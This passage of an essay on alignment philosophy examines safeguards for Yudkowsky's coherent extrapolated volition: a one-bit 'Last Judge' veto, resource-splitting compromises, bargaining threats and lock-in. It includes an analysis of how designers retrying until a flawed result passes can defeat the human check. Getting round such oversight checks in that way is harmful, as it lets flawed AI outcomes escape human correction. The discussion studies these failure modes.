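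Agreement may also become rarer the longer people reflect. In the discussion of *CEV*, a post about Yudkowsky's proposal, one participant thought it would be better to first find out what humanity agrees on and extrapolate only that. For example, East and West both condemn beating a dog for fun. An AI that started from this agreement might extend it to other animals, while an AI that extrapolated East and West separately might find that they no longer agreed about pigs. The safeguard can therefore be path dependent, because its result can change with whether the AI looks for agreement before or after extrapolating.

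Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, explains what to do when people's wishes differ. For example, if people disagree about pizza toppings but all want to stay alive, the AI should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings. If they seem to agree on nothing, the designers have probably chosen a poor method of extrapolation and should reconsider it.

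Requiring agreement can also preserve the designers' mistakes. While writing his proposal, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about agreement might make it too hard for humanity to replace the AI's original design with a better one. He noted that if people need a compromise to change anything, they will find it almost impossible to remove that requirement. He therefore wanted humanity to be able to rewrite the rules entirely if its agreement was strong enough.

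### A last human check

Extrapolated wishes could agree and still be terrible, so Yudkowsky considers having a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts. The judge would be chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness and could answer only 1 or 0.

But even a good future would probably shock the Judge. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Many would be appalled that the federal government had abolished slavery against the wishes of white voters in some states. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that.

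Arbital presents the same problem as a choice between two risks. If the ancient Greeks had built such an AI and looked at its plans, they might have canceled them because the future contained too few glorious deaths in battle. If they had refused on principle to look, they might have missed a programming error that destroyed the world. A one-bit answer is meant to reduce the temptation to redesign the future while letting someone stop a disaster. The page suggests that the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, to make sure that nothing else gets out.

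The check becomes less reliable if the designers keep trying until something passes. Suppose 10 percent of their attempts are good, 60 percent have flaws that the Judge will notice, and 30 percent have flaws that the Judge will miss. With a single attempt, the chance that the Judge approves a flawed result is 30 percent. With up to a dozen attempts, it rises to almost 75 percent, because the designers discard each result the Judge rejects and keep the first one it approves. Arbital warns against repeated attempts for much the same reason.

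The page also describes a check for cases where, for example, 90 percent of people would approve of keeping artificial people as slaves, however well informed they were. The AI would work out everyone's extrapolated wishes, then use those of the project's contributors to decide whether to accept or reject the whole result. After a rejection, the AI would start again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would lead to disregard for everyone else if given unchecked power. It would then test the new result against the contributors' extrapolated wishes and shut down if the result was rejected again.

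The contributors can't amend the result, so they have little opportunity to insert their own preferences. But an error they share with the rest of humanity would pass both votes.

### Compromise as insurance

People could also reduce the damage from a bad path by keeping several conclusions and dividing future resources among them. Suppose reflection leads to four end points, and nobody knows which is best. Choosing one at random would give each a 25 percent chance of receiving all the resources, while an equal split would guarantee each a quarter of them.

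How much it helps to share resources, rather than gamble on a one-in-four chance of getting them all, depends on what people value. For someone whose value grows with the square root of her resources, a guaranteed quarter of the resources gives half the possible value, twice the gamble's average. For someone who values each additional galaxy as much as the last, a quarter of the resources gives a quarter of the possible value, which equals the gamble's average. Sharing protects her from losing everything, but she can expect more than the gamble gives only if the groups also trade.

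Moorhouse and MacAskill think that such trade could be very valuable. A group that wants a comfortable, familiar utopia might take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to a group that wants as much happiness as possible. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups might also combine their aims, for example by building a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But people who agree about what matters may have less to offer each other. Two groups that care most about worship, but worship different gods, might find it easier to trade with environmentalists than with each other.

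A compromise also requires that people with the right views have some bargaining power. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will favor the best end point. A majority could also ban something that only a minority values.

Threats are another danger. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over their resources. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding an extreme version. Under one proposal for negotiating between moral views, the baseline is what would happen if a randomly chosen party became dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. A 1 percent chance of hell then cancels out the value of a guaranteed heaven, so this group could demand all the resources in return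 for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that negotiations should not start from the random-dictator baseline.

In a compromise, corrupted reflectors could do damage out of proportion to their number unless the rules prevent anyone from gaining an advantage by being willing to cause harm.

### Checking the checkers

Every safeguard relies on somebody's judgment, whether the supervisor's, the stored copy's or the Last Judge's. Any judge could be mistaken and so seems to need another judge, which leads to Carlsmith's regress.

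Yudkowsky does not require a perfect process. His safety rule is to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do, so programmers should rely on an AI to check itself only once it is significantly better at such checks than they are. The AI's first method of extrapolating people's wishes also needs only to be good enough to find a better one.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave a more ordinary version of this reply. Someone who is cold and tired when she faces a hard philosophical problem should first get warm and rest. If she has more money and time, she can organize a conference. At each stage she passes the problem to a version of herself who is better placed to solve it and can pass it on again. The commenter had no strong argument that this must work, but pointed out that people hold conferences because they expect to reach better conclusions.

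Yudkowsky accepts that several adequate starting methods might lead to different final methods, each best by its own standard. He also accepts that the programmers' choice of starting method might depend on a science-fiction novel or a bird chirping outside their window. He is content with this as long as the result is a good place to live. A moral realist has more reason to worry, because a pleasant future could still rest on a serious moral mistake.

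### When a safeguard becomes a form of lock-in

A guard that stops values from drifting may also stop them from improving. Suppose that reflection would produce six improvements and four corruptions, all of equal size, for a net gain of two. A guard that blocks three-quarters of the corruptions and half of the improvements leaves three improvements and one corruption, still a net gain of two. With eight improvements and two corruptions, the same guard would reduce the net gain from six to three and a half. With five of each, it would raise the net gain from zero to one and a quarter.

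Such a guard is therefore worth having only if reflection goes wrong fairly often, or if corruptions do more harm than improvements do good or are harder to undo. The second condition seems likely once people can edit their own minds, since some corruptions would then be permanent.

One critic of the long reflection has argued that nobody could build a safeguard that blocks only bad changes without already understanding good reflection very well. According to the critic, anyone who understood it that well could work out much of the answer directly and skip most of the thousands of years of reflection. This seems too strong, because a court can exclude a bribed witness without knowing whether the defendant is guilty, and people can forbid deception, or edits that would make a mind unable to change again, without knowing what everyone should value. But the critic is right about cases like the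 egoist novel, where the people applying the safeguard would have to decide whether the reader had learned something.

Removing every guard would not prevent lock-in either, since values that wander freely may eventually reach a state that preserves itself.

A safeguard could instead come with a way to remove it. Yudkowsky applies this idea to the AI itself, which would replace its own design or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against it. But a corrupted population might want to remove a safeguard for bad reasons. The valley could require two votes, fifty years apart, before anyone removed one. This would probably prevent removal out of passing enthusiasm while still allowing it out of settled conviction. However, many self-protecting doctrines would also last long enough to win both votes. The witch persecutions, for example, lasted about three centuries.
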